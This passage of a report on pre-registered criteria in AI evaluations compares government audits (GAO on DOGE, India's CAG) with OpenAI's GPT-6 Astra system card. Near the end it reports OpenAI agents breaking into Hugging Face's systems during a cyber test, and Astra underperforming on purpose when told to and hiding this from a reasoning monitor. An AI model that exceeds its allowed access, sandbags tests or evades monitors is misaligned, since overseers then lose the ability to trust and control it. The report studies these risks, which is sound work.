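The main analysis and the registered rule treat blank and repeated answers differently. GPT-5.2 returned no text for 18 of its 125 scored answers, and the main analysis gave each of these the maximum harm score of 4. The registered rule excluded them, which lowers the model's average from 1.13 to 0.64. The registered rule also combined the answers to each scenario. The main analysis counted every answer separately, even though some scenarios had five answers per model and others only one.

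Either treatment of the blanks is defensible. A blank answer is useless to a patient, but nearly all the blanks in the full set of answers occurred because the model had used up its output limit, so they may reflect the test settings more than caution. Because Gringras registered a rule and reported the result under both treatments, readers can see that the GPT-5.2 finding depends on this choice. His summary table lists the hypothesis as supported and gives the result under the registered rule in a footnote.

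Two other hypotheses also had more than one possible reading.

| Hypothesis | More favourable reading | Less favourable reading |
|---|---|---|
| All models show omission harm | 6 of 6 models, as analysed | 5 of 6, under the registered rule |
| Models do well on control scenarios, where caution is right | Met: the upper confidence bound for omission harm was 1.37, below the limit of 1.5 | Missed: the average was 1.15, above the target of 1 |
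| Models rarely make dangerous statements | 4 of 6 models, by average score | 3 of 6, by the registered confidence bound |

For the control scenarios, Gringras had registered both the target and the confidence rule, and he counted the hypothesis as supported because the result met the confidence rule. A developer that registered two such criteria without saying which one is decisive could claim success if its model met either. Gringras also reported two hypotheses as plainly unsupported. One was that models with more safety training would show a larger gap between their answers to patients and to doctors. With only five models to compare, he would have needed a correlation above 0.90 for a significant result, and he found 0.10.

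The more serious departure was including pilot data in the main analysis. The registration said that the analysis would not use results from pilot tests, but 540 of the 785 scores (69%) came from a pilot. Researchers usually keep pilot data out of the final test because they may have shaped their hypotheses around it. Gringras disclosed the departure, but the pilot data still isn't an independent test of the hypotheses.

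He also didn't keep the full records for the other 245 scores. Their omission scores are still available, so readers can recompute the results for omission harm but not for dangerous statements.

Even with registration, the size of the gap between patients and doctors depended on which model scored the answers. The average gap for five models was 0.38 points when Claude Opus 4.6 scored the answers and 0.22 when Google's Gemini 3 Flash did. For Opus's own answers, the gap was 0.65 when Opus scored them and 0.06 when Gemini did.

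### Four criteria and a second model

The most recent of the studies comes closest to having a complete success criterion. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, Li (2026) trained a small model to read reports of medical trials and decide whether a treatment significantly increased an outcome, significantly decreased it, or made no significant difference. Li claims that the model has a useful capability.

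Li wanted a model that is accurate and also knows how likely each answer is to be right. To measure the second property, he sorted the answers into 15 bins by the model's stated confidence and calculated the expected calibration error,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{15} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $N$ the total number, $\mathrm{acc}_b$ the share that were right and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ the average confidence. If a model was always 90% confident and was right 85% of the time, its error would be 0.05.

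The registered plan set four criteria and required the model to meet all of them on 1,218 test questions. Two used log loss, which penalizes a model most for being confident and wrong. One used macro-F1, an accuracy score that gives the three possible answers equal weight. The comparison model was Google's Gemma 4 31B, which is much larger but had no training for this task.

| Criterion | Original model | Released model |
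|---|---|---|
| Calibration error of at most 0.05 | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| Lower log loss than a baseline that ignores the article | Lower by 0.88 | Lower by 0.86 |
| Lower log loss than Gemma | Lower by 0.21 | Lower by 0.18 |
| Macro-F1 no lower than Gemma's | 0.940 against 0.863 | 0.925 against 0.867 |

For both log-loss criteria, the whole 95% confidence interval of the difference also had to lie below zero, and it did for both models.

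The table has two columns because Li changed which model he was testing. He registered the four criteria at 00:36 UTC on 1 October 2026 for a model trained on all the available articles, before any model had answered the test questions. That model passed. He then wanted to release a version trained only on articles with permissive licences, so at 15:31 the same day he filed an amendment applying the same criteria to it. He froze the final version of the released model the next day, before it had answered any test questions.

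The amendment kept the criteria, but Li already knew that a closely related model had passed them comfortably on the same questions. He also disclosed that the first model's test results had influenced three decisions about the second, including one not to use a larger base model. The second pass is therefore weaker evidence than the first. If Li had reported only the released model and the time of the amendment, readers could not have known this.

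Some of the criteria were also easy to meet. The baseline that ignores the article had a calibration error of 0.031, so it would have passed the first criterion. It fails overall only because the other criteria require more than calibration. Gemma was a fairly weak comparison too, because it wasn't trained for the task, unlike the model it was compared with, and Li didn't adjust its prompt to improve its score.

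Li also fixed in advance how to interpret several further checks, and one of them exposed a weakness that the four criteria had missed. Swapping the treatment and the comparison in a question should change the right answer from "increased" to "decreased" or the reverse, but the released model changed only 67% of these answers. In another check, the title of an article alone improved the model's answers, perhaps because some titles state the result or because the trial was in the model's training data. The test answers have been public since 2019, so registering a study can't guarantee that a model hasn't learned them.

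Outsiders can check more of Li's study than of the others, because its model, code, results and registration are public. At the hardware prices Li reports, running the released model on all 1,218 questions costs about 36 cents. That low cost would also have made unreported tests easy to run, and readers have to take Li's word that there were none.

### Does fixing the criterion change the result?

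None of the four studies compares otherwise identical evaluations with and without a pre-specified criterion. Thomas and colleagues come closest, but they simulated a dishonest researcher instead of observing real ones. The other three studies can only compare different analyses of the same data. In Hong and colleagues' biology trial and Gringras's IatroBench, the registered analysis gave a less striking result than an alternative did. This is consistent with researchers tending to prefer the stronger result when they are free to choose. But both studies reported both results, so they don't show how often other researchers would have left out the weaker one.

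All these researchers chose to register their plans and disclose departures from them, so they may be more careful than most. Only the biology trial tested a dangerous capability of the kind that developers' safety policies cover.

Researchers could test pre-specification directly by giving several teams the same model and safety claim, and randomly assigning half of them to register their success criteria in advance. A separate group could then check each team's conclusion on new test items. The model runs would be cheap, and most of the cost would be the evaluators' time.

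## What do auditors find when they try to verify government performance claims?

Government agencies report on their own performance, and public auditors can often check those reports against records that other outsiders can't see. In August 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, published an audit of the savings that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) claimed. President Trump created DOGE in January 2025, and from February it ran a web page called the Wall of Receipts, which listed contracts, grants and leases that it said agencies had terminated, with the savings it claimed from each.

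GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) covers $110.3 billion in claimed savings: $61.0 billion from contracts, $49.2 billion from grants and $0.1 billion from leases. DOGE claimed $215 billion in total, but GAO didn't examine the rest, which came from categories such as job cuts and asset sales. Elon Musk, who led DOGE in its early months, had initially suggested $2 trillion, according to The Center Square. GAO tried to trace the claimed savings to official records and reproduce them, but didn't assess whether DOGE had reached any such target.

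DOGE had published a rule for calculating savings. For each contract,

$$\text{savings} = V - O$$

where $V$ is the most the government could spend under the contract, including optional extensions, and $O$ is the amount it has already obligated, or committed to the contract.

### Matching the list to official records

GAO first looked for each contract in the Federal Procurement Data System, where agencies must record their contracts and any changes to them. DOGE had left out contract numbers and other identifying details for 3,751 of the 13,476 contracts (27.8%), including all 3,506 at USAID, the foreign aid agency. DOGE originally published the USAID details but removed them by the end of March 2025. The removal was attributed to "legal reasons", according to CBS News' *DOGE's "wall of receipts" riddled with inaccuracies and unsubstantiated claims* (2026).

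GAO had downloaded the USAID details before they disappeared and used them to find 1,864 of those contracts. It identified some Defense Department contracts from their descriptions. In total, it matched 11,620 contracts to the database. The 1,856 it couldn't match accounted for $7.2 billion of the claimed savings.

DOGE also provided no archive of earlier versions of the page. GAO started saving a copy every day on 30 March 2025, so it could later see which items DOGE had removed.

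DOGE had listed every contract as terminated, but contracts the database showed as fully or partly terminated accounted for only 43.2% of the claimed savings. Another 2,503 contracts, with $27.4 billion in claimed savings, had no termination on record. (Elsewhere in its report, GAO puts the number at "almost 2,000".) Agencies could still have saved money on these contracts by reducing their scope or taking back funds. The database also lacks some real terminations because USAID lost so many staff that nobody updated several thousand records. GAO thinks this affects the percentages only marginally.

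### Did DOGE follow its own formula?

GAO then applied DOGE's formula to each matched contract and compared the result with the published savings. If the two differed, GAO tried other calculations.

| Result of GAO's check | Contracts | Claimed savings | Share of savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stated formula gives DOGE's figure | 7,710 | $16.8 billion | 27.5% |
| A different calculation gives DOGE's figure | 1,431 | $12.7 billion | 20.8% |
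| GAO found no calculation that gives DOGE's figure | 2,479 | $24.3 billion | 39.8% |
| GAO couldn't match the contract | 1,856 | $7.2 billion | 11.8% |

GAO combines the two middle rows and concludes that DOGE didn't follow its stated method for 60.7% of the savings. For $12.7 billion of this, DOGE's figure matched either the funds an agency had taken back or the reduction in the contract's maximum value. Nobody outside DOGE knows where the other $24.3 billion came from.

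The result looks better if each contract counts equally. DOGE followed its formula on 57% of the contracts, so it could truthfully have said it did so in most cases. But those contracts were mostly small or had little or no claimed savings. Like the invented chatbot's refusal rate, the compliance rate depends on how much weight each case gets.

A figure that matches the formula can still overstate the real saving, because $V$ is a ceiling and agencies often spend less. Suppose a contract allows up to $100 million, and the agency has committed $30 million and would have stopped at $50 million. The formula gives a saving of $70 million, but the real saving is at most $20 million. The formula also leaves out what the government may owe the contractor for ending the contract early.

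### What happened to 21 contracts

GAO reviewed the files of 21 contracts at the Defense Department and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and questioned the officials responsible to find out what the agencies had actually done. It chose 17 contracts from those with the largest claimed savings at each department and four for which DOGE had claimed no savings, so the results don't represent the whole list.

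DOGE had claimed about $7.5 billion in savings on these contracts. Agencies had taken back $77.8 million in committed funds, about 1% of that. They had also lowered the ceilings of several contracts by much larger amounts, but GAO counts these reductions only as potential cost avoidance, because an agency can raise the ceiling again or buy the same work under another contract.

| Contract | Savings DOGE claimed | What GAO found |
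|---|---|---|
| IT support for military medical facilities | $1.76 billion | The agency changed nothing. |
| IT modernisation at Air Force sites | $4 billion | The Air Force lowered the ceiling by $3.75 billion and could raise it again. |
| Financial systems at a defence security agency | $28.4 million | The agency cut the work, then gave the same company a new $27.4 million contract to do it. |
| Public health reporting registry | $14.7 million | The contract ran to its end with $141,489 left over. |
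| Support for Covid-19 testing | $0 | The agency took back $50.2 million. |

DOGE first marked the military medical contract for termination. After meeting with Pentagon officials, it agreed not to terminate it but kept the savings on the page. The Center Square reports that the savings were still listed when GAO published the audit.

The Covid-19 contract accounts for almost two thirds of the $77.8 million, and Congress has since cancelled nearly all of that funding. DOGE claimed no saving from the contract, though it was probably the clearest one in the sample. Using the contract's ceiling would have been misleading. The ceiling was $1.14 billion when HHS signed the contract in 2022, but HHS never committed more than $54 million, so DOGE's formula would have given a saving of about $1.09 billion.

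Agencies took back only $27.6 million on the other 20 contracts, and the Air Force put about $9.5 million of that back into two of them.

GAO's list of the contracts also lets readers find possible errors. DOGE claimed $21,612,519 in savings on an Air Force cybersecurity contract, but the Air Force took back nothing from that contract and exactly $21,612,519 from a different one in the sample. Someone may have credited the money to the wrong contract, though the error could also be in GAO's table.

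CBS News reviewed three of the largest cuts that DOGE had claimed by August 2025 and found savings of less than 3% of the stated amounts.

### Grants that GAO couldn't verify

DOGE said it used the same formula for grants, but USAspending.gov, the government's public spending database, doesn't list the total value of each grant. Without $V$, GAO couldn't apply the formula to any of them. It also couldn't find 3,528 of the 15,887 grants in the database, and these accounted for 52% of the claimed grant savings. DOGE left out the links for about 98% of the savings it claimed on HHS grants but included them for about 94% of the savings it claimed on USAID grants.

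GAO tried three other formulas, based on how much funding a grant had, how much the agency had committed and how much it had paid out. At least one of them reproduced DOGE's figure for 2,334 grants, which accounted for $1.9 billion in claimed savings. GAO couldn't verify the method for the remaining $47.3 billion, or 96% of the claimed grant savings.

The audit doesn't show that those savings are false, because GAO used the database as it stood in February 2026 and some amounts may have changed since DOGE did its calculations. A match is also weak evidence, because GAO tried three formulas and some figures may have matched by chance. GAO guarded against this in part by ignoring certain matches where the savings were zero. Even for the grants it matched, GAO couldn't tell whether DOGE had allowed for the cost of closing them.

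Some press reports overstated this finding. MeriTalk's *GAO Says DOGE ‘Wall of Receipts’ Contains Inaccurate Savings Estimates* (2026) applied the 96% to all of DOGE's claimed savings. The $47.3 billion in unverified grant savings is about 43% of the $110.3 billion GAO examined.

### Leases that were already ending

GAO made the most progress verifying the lease savings, although DOGE had not published its method for calculating them. The General Services Administration, which rents office space for other agencies, records each lease's rent, expiry date and termination date. Its officials said they multiplied the daily rent by the number of days cut from the lease. GAO confirmed that this calculation gives DOGE's figure for most leases.

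DOGE reported total savings of $113 million on 264 leases, but the individual savings it listed add up to only $53.5 million. This was the largest error, and finding it required no special access.

Officials also told GAO that 108 of the 264 leases, with $15.3 million in claimed savings, were already on their way to termination before DOGE existed. The government may well save that money, but it would have done so without DOGE. GAO found another $7.3 million in overstated savings, mostly because 44 of the listed leases were still active. After these corrections, $31.8 million remained, or 28% of DOGE's total.

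Even this doesn't include moving costs or penalties for leaving early. In one case, the government gave notice on a lease, the agency then decided to stay, and the landlord refused to cancel the notice. The new lease costs over $1.5 million more a year for at least five years, a total of more than $7.5 million, or nearly a quarter of the remaining savings.

DOGE corrected some of its lease claims. On 30 March 2025 it listed 679 leases with about $400 million in savings. By October, after agencies asked to keep their space, it had removed 415 of those leases and the $346 million in savings attributed to them.

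### What DOGE and the White House said

DOGE didn't answer GAO's written questions or meeting requests, and it didn't comment on the draft report. GAO therefore couldn't find out why so many figures didn't match the formula. GAO made one recommendation, that the page prominently display the known problems with its data, and lists it as still open.

The fullest defence of the figures came in 2025, before the audit, when White House spokesman Harrison Fields told the Daily Beast that "all numbers are rigorously scrubbed with agency procurement officials". He said the savings could come from terminations, unused extensions, reduced scope or lower ceilings. This fits GAO's finding that, for $12.7 billion, a different calculation gave DOGE's figure. But if DOGE used several methods on purpose, readers had no way to know, because the page described only one.

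When The Center Square asked about the audit's findings, a White House official discussed only DOGE employees' ethics training and financial disclosures. The White House didn't respond to FedScoop's request for comment for *DOGE ‘Wall of Receipts’ padded figures, included baseless claims*. DOGE's temporary organisation had closed on 4 July, and MeriTalk reports that the White House doesn't plan a final assessment of DOGE's performance.

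Supporters of DOGE might suspect bias because two Democratic senators requested the audit. But DOGE could have answered the audit's criticism by publishing its calculations, and anyone can add up the lease savings.

### A stated rule and missing records

The DOGE audit shows that auditors need both a published rule and published records to check whether an organization followed its own method. For leases, DOGE stated no rule, but GAO could reconstruct the calculation because the rent and the dates were on file. For grants, DOGE stated a rule, but one of the two numbers in it was missing from the public record. GAO had both for most contracts, and only there could it show that DOGE had departed from its own method.

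If an AI developer defines a successful attack precisely but publishes only a percentage, its readers are in the same position as GAO was with the grants.

### India's forest target

Auditors can reach a much clearer verdict when a programme has a numerical target and a deadline. In 2014, India's Cabinet approved targets that gave the Green India Mission four years to improve 1.4 million hectares of existing forest and increase forest cover on another 1.4 million. *Green India Mission* (2026), a report by India's Comptroller and Auditor General, compares these targets with what 16 states and territories had done by March 2025, seven years after the deadline.

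| Aim | Target | Area covered by March 2025 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve existing forest | 1,400,000 hectares | 113,840 hectares | 91.87% |
| Increase forest cover | 1,400,000 hectares | 34,090 hectares | 97.57% |

The government's definition of success is clear, and such a shortfall is too large for any plausible data error to explain.

Comparing the results with the target doesn't show why the mission failed. The government had planned to spend ₹130 billion, most of it from other programmes, but that money never came, and the mission received only ₹11.5 billion in ten years. At the planned cost per hectare, and ignoring inflation, this would have paid for about 248,000 hectares. The states covered 148,000, or 60% of that. So lack of money explains most of the shortfall, but the mission also achieved less than planned with the money it had.

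CAG's *Audit Report on Green India Mission Tabled* (2026), the press release, states that an increase in forest cover "was observed" on the 34,090 hectares. The full report describes the combined 148,000 hectares as land where the mission had carried out afforestation work, but planting trees on a site doesn't mean that a forest grew there.

CAG checked this against evidence that didn't come from the states. Its staff visited planting sites with GPS devices and looked at the reported site boundaries on Google Earth. Researchers at the Indian Institute of Science compared images of the sites over time. In nine states, 70% of the areas planted between 2016-17 and 2019-20 showed no noticeable change attributable to the mission by 2024. The auditors found undersized saplings, badly chosen sites, inflated figures and sites with overlapping coordinates.

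Such images may not show some real improvements, especially those to existing forests. But most of the errors that CAG found in the states' data overstated their achievements, so the true shortfalls are probably larger than the table shows.

The government has changed the target more than once. A 2011 plan aimed for 10 million hectares in ten years, and the Cabinet approved 2.8 million in 2014. In 2021 the environment ministry adopted a target of 25 million hectares by 2030, but as of September 2025 it had issued no guidelines for reaching it. Because each target appears in a dated document, CAG could measure the mission against the one that applied and report the others. If the ministry had replaced the old number on a web page, the failure to reach 2.8 million hectares would have been much easier to overlook.

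A second Indian audit shows that a simple pass mark can leave out how serious a failure is and what kind it is. In April 2018, the Railway Board ordered every station to provide a set of minimum amenities, including drinking water, latrines and seats, by 31 August that year. According to Firoz (2026), in *CAG audit reveals implementation failures in Green India Mission*, CAG examined 512 stations years later and found 458 of them (89%) deficient. That figure shows that the railways missed the deadline, but not how badly. It also doesn't show which amenities fell short, which passengers would want to know. The railways' own database showed too few drinking-water taps at 2,035 stations but too few latrines at only 201.

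### Targets without evidence in Gauteng

A target doesn't help if the agency can't show what it achieved. The Department of Social Development in Gauteng, the South African province that includes Johannesburg, reported meeting 86% of its 2025/26 targets for social welfare services and 73% of those for children and families. allAfrica reports that the Auditor-General couldn't verify either figure, because the department provided no supporting evidence.

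The auditors examined only these two programmes. The department's claim to have met "at least 83%" of its targets overall may be true, but readers have little reason to rely on it.

The department had also lowered some targets during the year because of funding cuts. It reduced its food relief target from about 400,000 people to 332,000, and its target for a poverty programme from 465,000 to 393,000. It then exceeded both new targets.

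A department with less money may have good reason to lower a target, since readers would learn little from an impossible one about how well it used its remaining funds. But changing a target during the year can also turn a likely failure into a success. When the department changed these targets, it may already have had a good idea of how many people it would reach.

Readers can't see such changes in the share of targets met. Suppose a department meets 14 of its 20 targets and reports 70%. If it lowers three of the other targets far enough to meet them, it can report 85% without helping any more people. Readers can judge the change only if the department reports the original target, the new one, the result, and the date and reason for the change. In Gauteng, readers could then tell whether the department reached the original target of 400,000 people or only slightly more than 332,000.

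An AI developer that raises its limit on successful attacks halfway through testing should likewise report both limits.

The department told allAfrica that it had drawn up a plan to address the auditors' findings and was checking progress every week.

### Auditing performance reports every year

South Africa's Auditor-General checks performance reports as part of its annual audits. In what it calls the audit of predetermined objectives, it tests whether the reported information is useful and reliable. Usefulness depends on whether the department set clear, measurable targets relevant to its purpose, and reliability on whether the records support the reported results. Gauteng's department failed the reliability test.

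Australia's Auditor-General audits annual performance statements, in which government bodies compare their results with measures they published beforehand. Regular audits give agencies a reason to keep good records, because they know auditors will ask for them. DOGE, by contrast, had already been publishing savings figures for about four months when GAO began its audit.

The European Union's pandemic recovery fund pays governments when they reach agreed milestones and targets, instead of reimbursing what they have spent, and the European Court of Auditors examines the payments. This gives both sides a strong reason to define each milestone clearly, but it also favours milestones that are easy to prove. A government can show that it passed a law by a certain date much more easily than it can show that the law improved anything.

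### Outputs and outcomes

Auditors distinguish a programme's outputs, which are what it produces, from its outcomes, which are the changes it was meant to bring about. For the Green India Mission, hectares planted are an output, while forest growth and carbon storage are outcomes. Only two of the 16 states and territories had assessed how much carbon their forests stored, although carbon storage was one of the mission's main purposes.

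GAO's *Federal Programs* (2026), a summary of its recent audits, concludes that US programmes often track their spending and outputs but not whether they solve the problems they exist to solve. For example, a programme might count how many people received benefits but not how many were better off as a result. GAO looks for whether programmes set goals, collect data on progress and use the data to assess results.

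It found all three in 12 of 15 federal programmes that serve only pregnant women, young children and their families. This is better than GAO's general picture of federal programmes would suggest. The 12 programmes can check whether they are meeting their goals, but they may not be meeting them.

GAO's example of a successful reform has the same limitation. The Securing the Cities programme helps state and local governments detect and deter nuclear terrorism. In 2019, GAO found that the Department of Homeland Security wasn't collecting the information it needed to assess the programme. By 2024, the department had set goals, performance measures and milestones. GAO concludes that the department can now monitor the programme better, but doesn't conclude that the cities are safer. Because nuclear terrorism is so rare, the absence of an attack provides almost no evidence of whether the programme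 works, and the department has to rely on intermediate measures. Developers who test whether an AI model could help someone make a pathogen face the same difficulty.

An outcome may improve for reasons unrelated to the programme. Forest and tree cover rose from 24.62% of India's land area to 25.17% between the national surveys of 2021 and 2023. The Green India Mission had carried out only about 5% of its planned work, but anyone judging it by this increase might call it a success.

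GAO recommends a different kind of evaluation for each of these questions. A process evaluation checks whether staff are running a programme as intended. An outcome evaluation checks whether conditions changed in line with the programme's goals, and an impact evaluation compares the results with what would have happened without the programme. The 108 leases that were already ending raise a question of impact. Such studies take more work than counting outputs, and in a 2020 survey only about a third of federal managers said they had access to them.

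Most AI safety tests measure something closer to an output than an outcome. The invented chatbot's refusal rate shows how it responded to 1,000 test requests, but the outcome hospitals care about is whether fewer attackers get into their networks. A developer can set a refusal threshold and meet it without knowing whether the refusals made any difference to attackers, who may have other tools.

### What readers of AI tests can and can't copy

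GAO and CAG could check the figures against sources that the audited agencies didn't control. Procurement officials had entered the contract data for their own purposes, and satellites photographed the planting sites regardless of whether trees had been planted. AI tests seldom produce a second, independent record. If a developer reports that its chatbot refused 980 of 1,000 requests, the only evidence is usually in the developer's own files.

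Unlike auditors of past spending, readers can run a test again. Anyone with access to the chatbot can send it hostile requests and count the refusals. But the public version may differ from the one the developer tested, and the developer can change it at any time. Outsiders would need the developer's help to run a test with the safeguards switched off.

Auditors also have a legal right to ask for records, although DOGE, USAID and the Gauteng department all failed to provide some of the records their auditors wanted. An auditor can still publish that it couldn't verify a claim. GAO sent DOGE a draft for comment and published it without receiving a response. METR, by contrast, needed OpenAI's approval for its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Audits of AI companies could give outsiders a similar right of access, but most readers of a system card don't have that right today.

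Even with that power, auditing is slow. GAO worked on the DOGE report from June 2025 to August 2026 and published it a month after DOGE's temporary organisation closed. A developer might release several new models in that time, so an audit at this pace would come too late to affect the decision to release the first of them.

Developers could make many of these checks possible without waiting for an auditor. They could give every test item a permanent identifier and publish its result, so that readers could add up the total. If some prompts are too dangerous to publish, developers could list only their identifiers, categories and results. Developers could also keep earlier versions of the report online, and mark and date any changes to the thresholds.

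Readers can keep their own archives too. GAO downloaded a public web page every day, which required no legal powers, and the USAID details it saved let it trace 1,864 contracts that other readers could no longer identify. Readers can save each version of a system card in the same way and compare versions when a number or threshold changes.

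## Which criteria have AI developers set in advance, and what happened when models reached them?

Most leading AI developers have published a safety framework, a policy that names the capabilities they consider dangerous and describes what they will do if a model acquires one. Companies began publishing these policies voluntarily in September 2023, and sixteen companies promised to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve such policies by December 2025. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

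A framework usually has three parts: a capability threshold, which describes in words what a dangerous model could do; tests to judge whether a model has reached the threshold; and a response the developer promises to make if it has.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model reaches the next level, "Critical", if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or could complete the whole engineering process without a human. At that level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

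Someone has to decide whether a test result amounts to "meaningful assistance", for example whether a score of 60% on a written biology exam would be enough. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group receives a report on the test results. According to Samadi, the decision also reflects a judgment of the evidence as a whole and of how robust the methods are.

Microsoft defends using thresholds written in words rather than numbers in its framework because they "offer important flexibility" while methods of assessing risk are still developing. Tests go out of date quickly, so a score that seemed alarming two years ago may mean little today. But readers can't apply such a threshold themselves and have to rely on the developer's judgment.

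METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers, suggests publishing numerical thresholds alongside written criteria. "Early warning thresholds" are scores below which the developer is confident that a model lacks the dangerous capability. "Hazardous capability indicators" are the developer's best estimate of how a model with the capability would score. A result between the two would not settle whether the model has the capability. The template leaves the numbers blank for each company to fill in and has the company publicly record and justify every change.

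In 2024, OpenAI tested how persuasive its model GPT-4o was. Samadi reports that OpenAI used thresholds it described as pre-registered. The voice version was rated low risk, while the text version "marginally" crossed into medium, and OpenAI rated persuasion medium risk overall. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but no longer persuasion.

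### Four biology tests and one verdict

OpenAI released its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how the company uses test scores to assign a level. OpenAI thinks a novice's main obstacle is a lack of laboratory skill, so it uses four written tests of laboratory troubleshooting and gives each an "indicative threshold" based on human experts' scores.

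| Written test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counted three of the four scores as above their thresholds and, as a precaution, decided to treat Astra as High. It gives no rule for combining the tests, so readers can't tell whether two scores above their thresholds would have been enough.

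Astra would have scored two if OpenAI had treated refusals as wrong answers. On the test of hands-on knowledge, its score would be 63.3% (38 of 60) with the 16 refusals counted as wrong and 90.0% (54 of 60) with them counted as correct. Excluding those 16 questions would give 86% (38 of 44), which is also above the threshold.

OpenAI counts refusals as correct because a model may know what it declines to reveal. This is cautious, but it makes a model look more capable when it refuses more often. A model that refused every question would score 100% on all four tests. OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in some of Astra's scores to the model's safety training rather than to greater ability.

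The "High" label therefore means that OpenAI decided to act as if Astra had reached the threshold, which is a weaker claim than saying it did. OpenAI adds that studies of people working in laboratories, such as Hong and colleagues' trial, might eventually change the conclusion. It also thinks two of the tests may have become too easy to be useful, and it may retire them.

A developer needs stronger evidence to conclude that a model is safe than to apply a precautionary label. If OpenAI is wrong to treat Astra as High, legitimate researchers lose some help, but if it is wrong to conclude that Astra is below Critical, it may release the model without necessary safeguards.

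For Critical, OpenAI used four tests of biological design, in which the model predicts the results of laboratory experiments. Astra scored below the indicative threshold on all four. It came closest on a test that OpenAI had used before, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. It was much further away on the other three. On one of them, its best score was 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75.

Those three tests are new, and OpenAI published their thresholds in the same document as Astra's scores. It based the thresholds on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It calls them preliminary and expects to change them. OpenAI may have set the thresholds before testing Astra, but the card has no dates that would let readers check. Astra's scores were far enough from the thresholds that a modest change to the thresholds wouldn't have altered the verdict.

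OpenAI also reported Astra's results on two tests it was retiring. In one, some interim versions of the model had worked out from a software variable's name that exactly one of five options was correct. Astra scored far below the old thresholds too, so readers can see that OpenAI didn't avoid an unwelcome result by replacing the tests.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

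OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August, after a few days of testing Astra, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that the model had reached Critical. Without waiting for proof, it paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring the model's reasoning wherever it worked as an agent.

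On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that Astra had reached the threshold. Part of the evidence was a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. Astra had probably seen some of the flaws in training, which weakened this evidence. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

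The most direct evidence came from attacks on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal and standard research tools, and supervised it without offering any ideas. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy lacked some of the official release's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

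Irregular, an outside security company, also found large gains. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

Whether this evidence meets the threshold depends on what "many" and "hardened" mean. OpenAI describes successful attacks on one browser and one operating system, and Irregular adds browsers, phones and cloud databases that weren't fully hardened. A strict reader could conclude that Astra hadn't met the first condition. OpenAI's summary of the threshold is looser than the official text because it refers to "many well-protected systems" and leaves out "critical" and "of all severity levels".

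Here the vague wording led to more caution, because OpenAI chose the reading that required stronger safeguards. Another developer could use the same wording to reach the opposite conclusion from the same evidence, and outsiders would have no number to challenge it with. Outsiders also couldn't repeat the attacks, because OpenAI reasonably withheld the product names while the flaws remained unfixed.

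OpenAI released Astra two days after declaring it Critical, and 27 days after first announcing that it might be. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers. The framework allows such a release if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI judged that they did. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but published no minimum refusal rate for Astra. The full case is in an internal report, and the system card contains only a summary because some details could help attackers.

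OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and held back larger training runs until 28 August. It links the two-week pause to an earlier incident that didn't involve Astra, in which its agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a cyber test. The pause therefore isn't clear evidence that reaching a threshold makes a developer stop.

### An unpublished threshold for self-improvement

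OpenAI also tests whether its models could speed up AI research. In one test, the model has to find 41 real bugs that took OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, which corresponds to 32 bugs. OpenAI writes that this is below its indicative threshold for High, but the card doesn't state the threshold. Readers would draw very different conclusions about the next model depending on whether the threshold is, for example, 80% or 95%.

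The card gives no High threshold for the other four tests in this category, so readers have to accept its verdict that Astra is below High. OpenAI could publish the missing thresholds without helping anyone misuse the model, since they would reveal neither the bugs nor the solutions.

Low scores also count as evidence only if the model was trying. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not catch this behaviour reliably. Astra did this only when instructed, so the experiment shows that it can hide its ability, not that it did so in the other tests.

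### Why Opus 5.5 reached CB-1 but not CB-2

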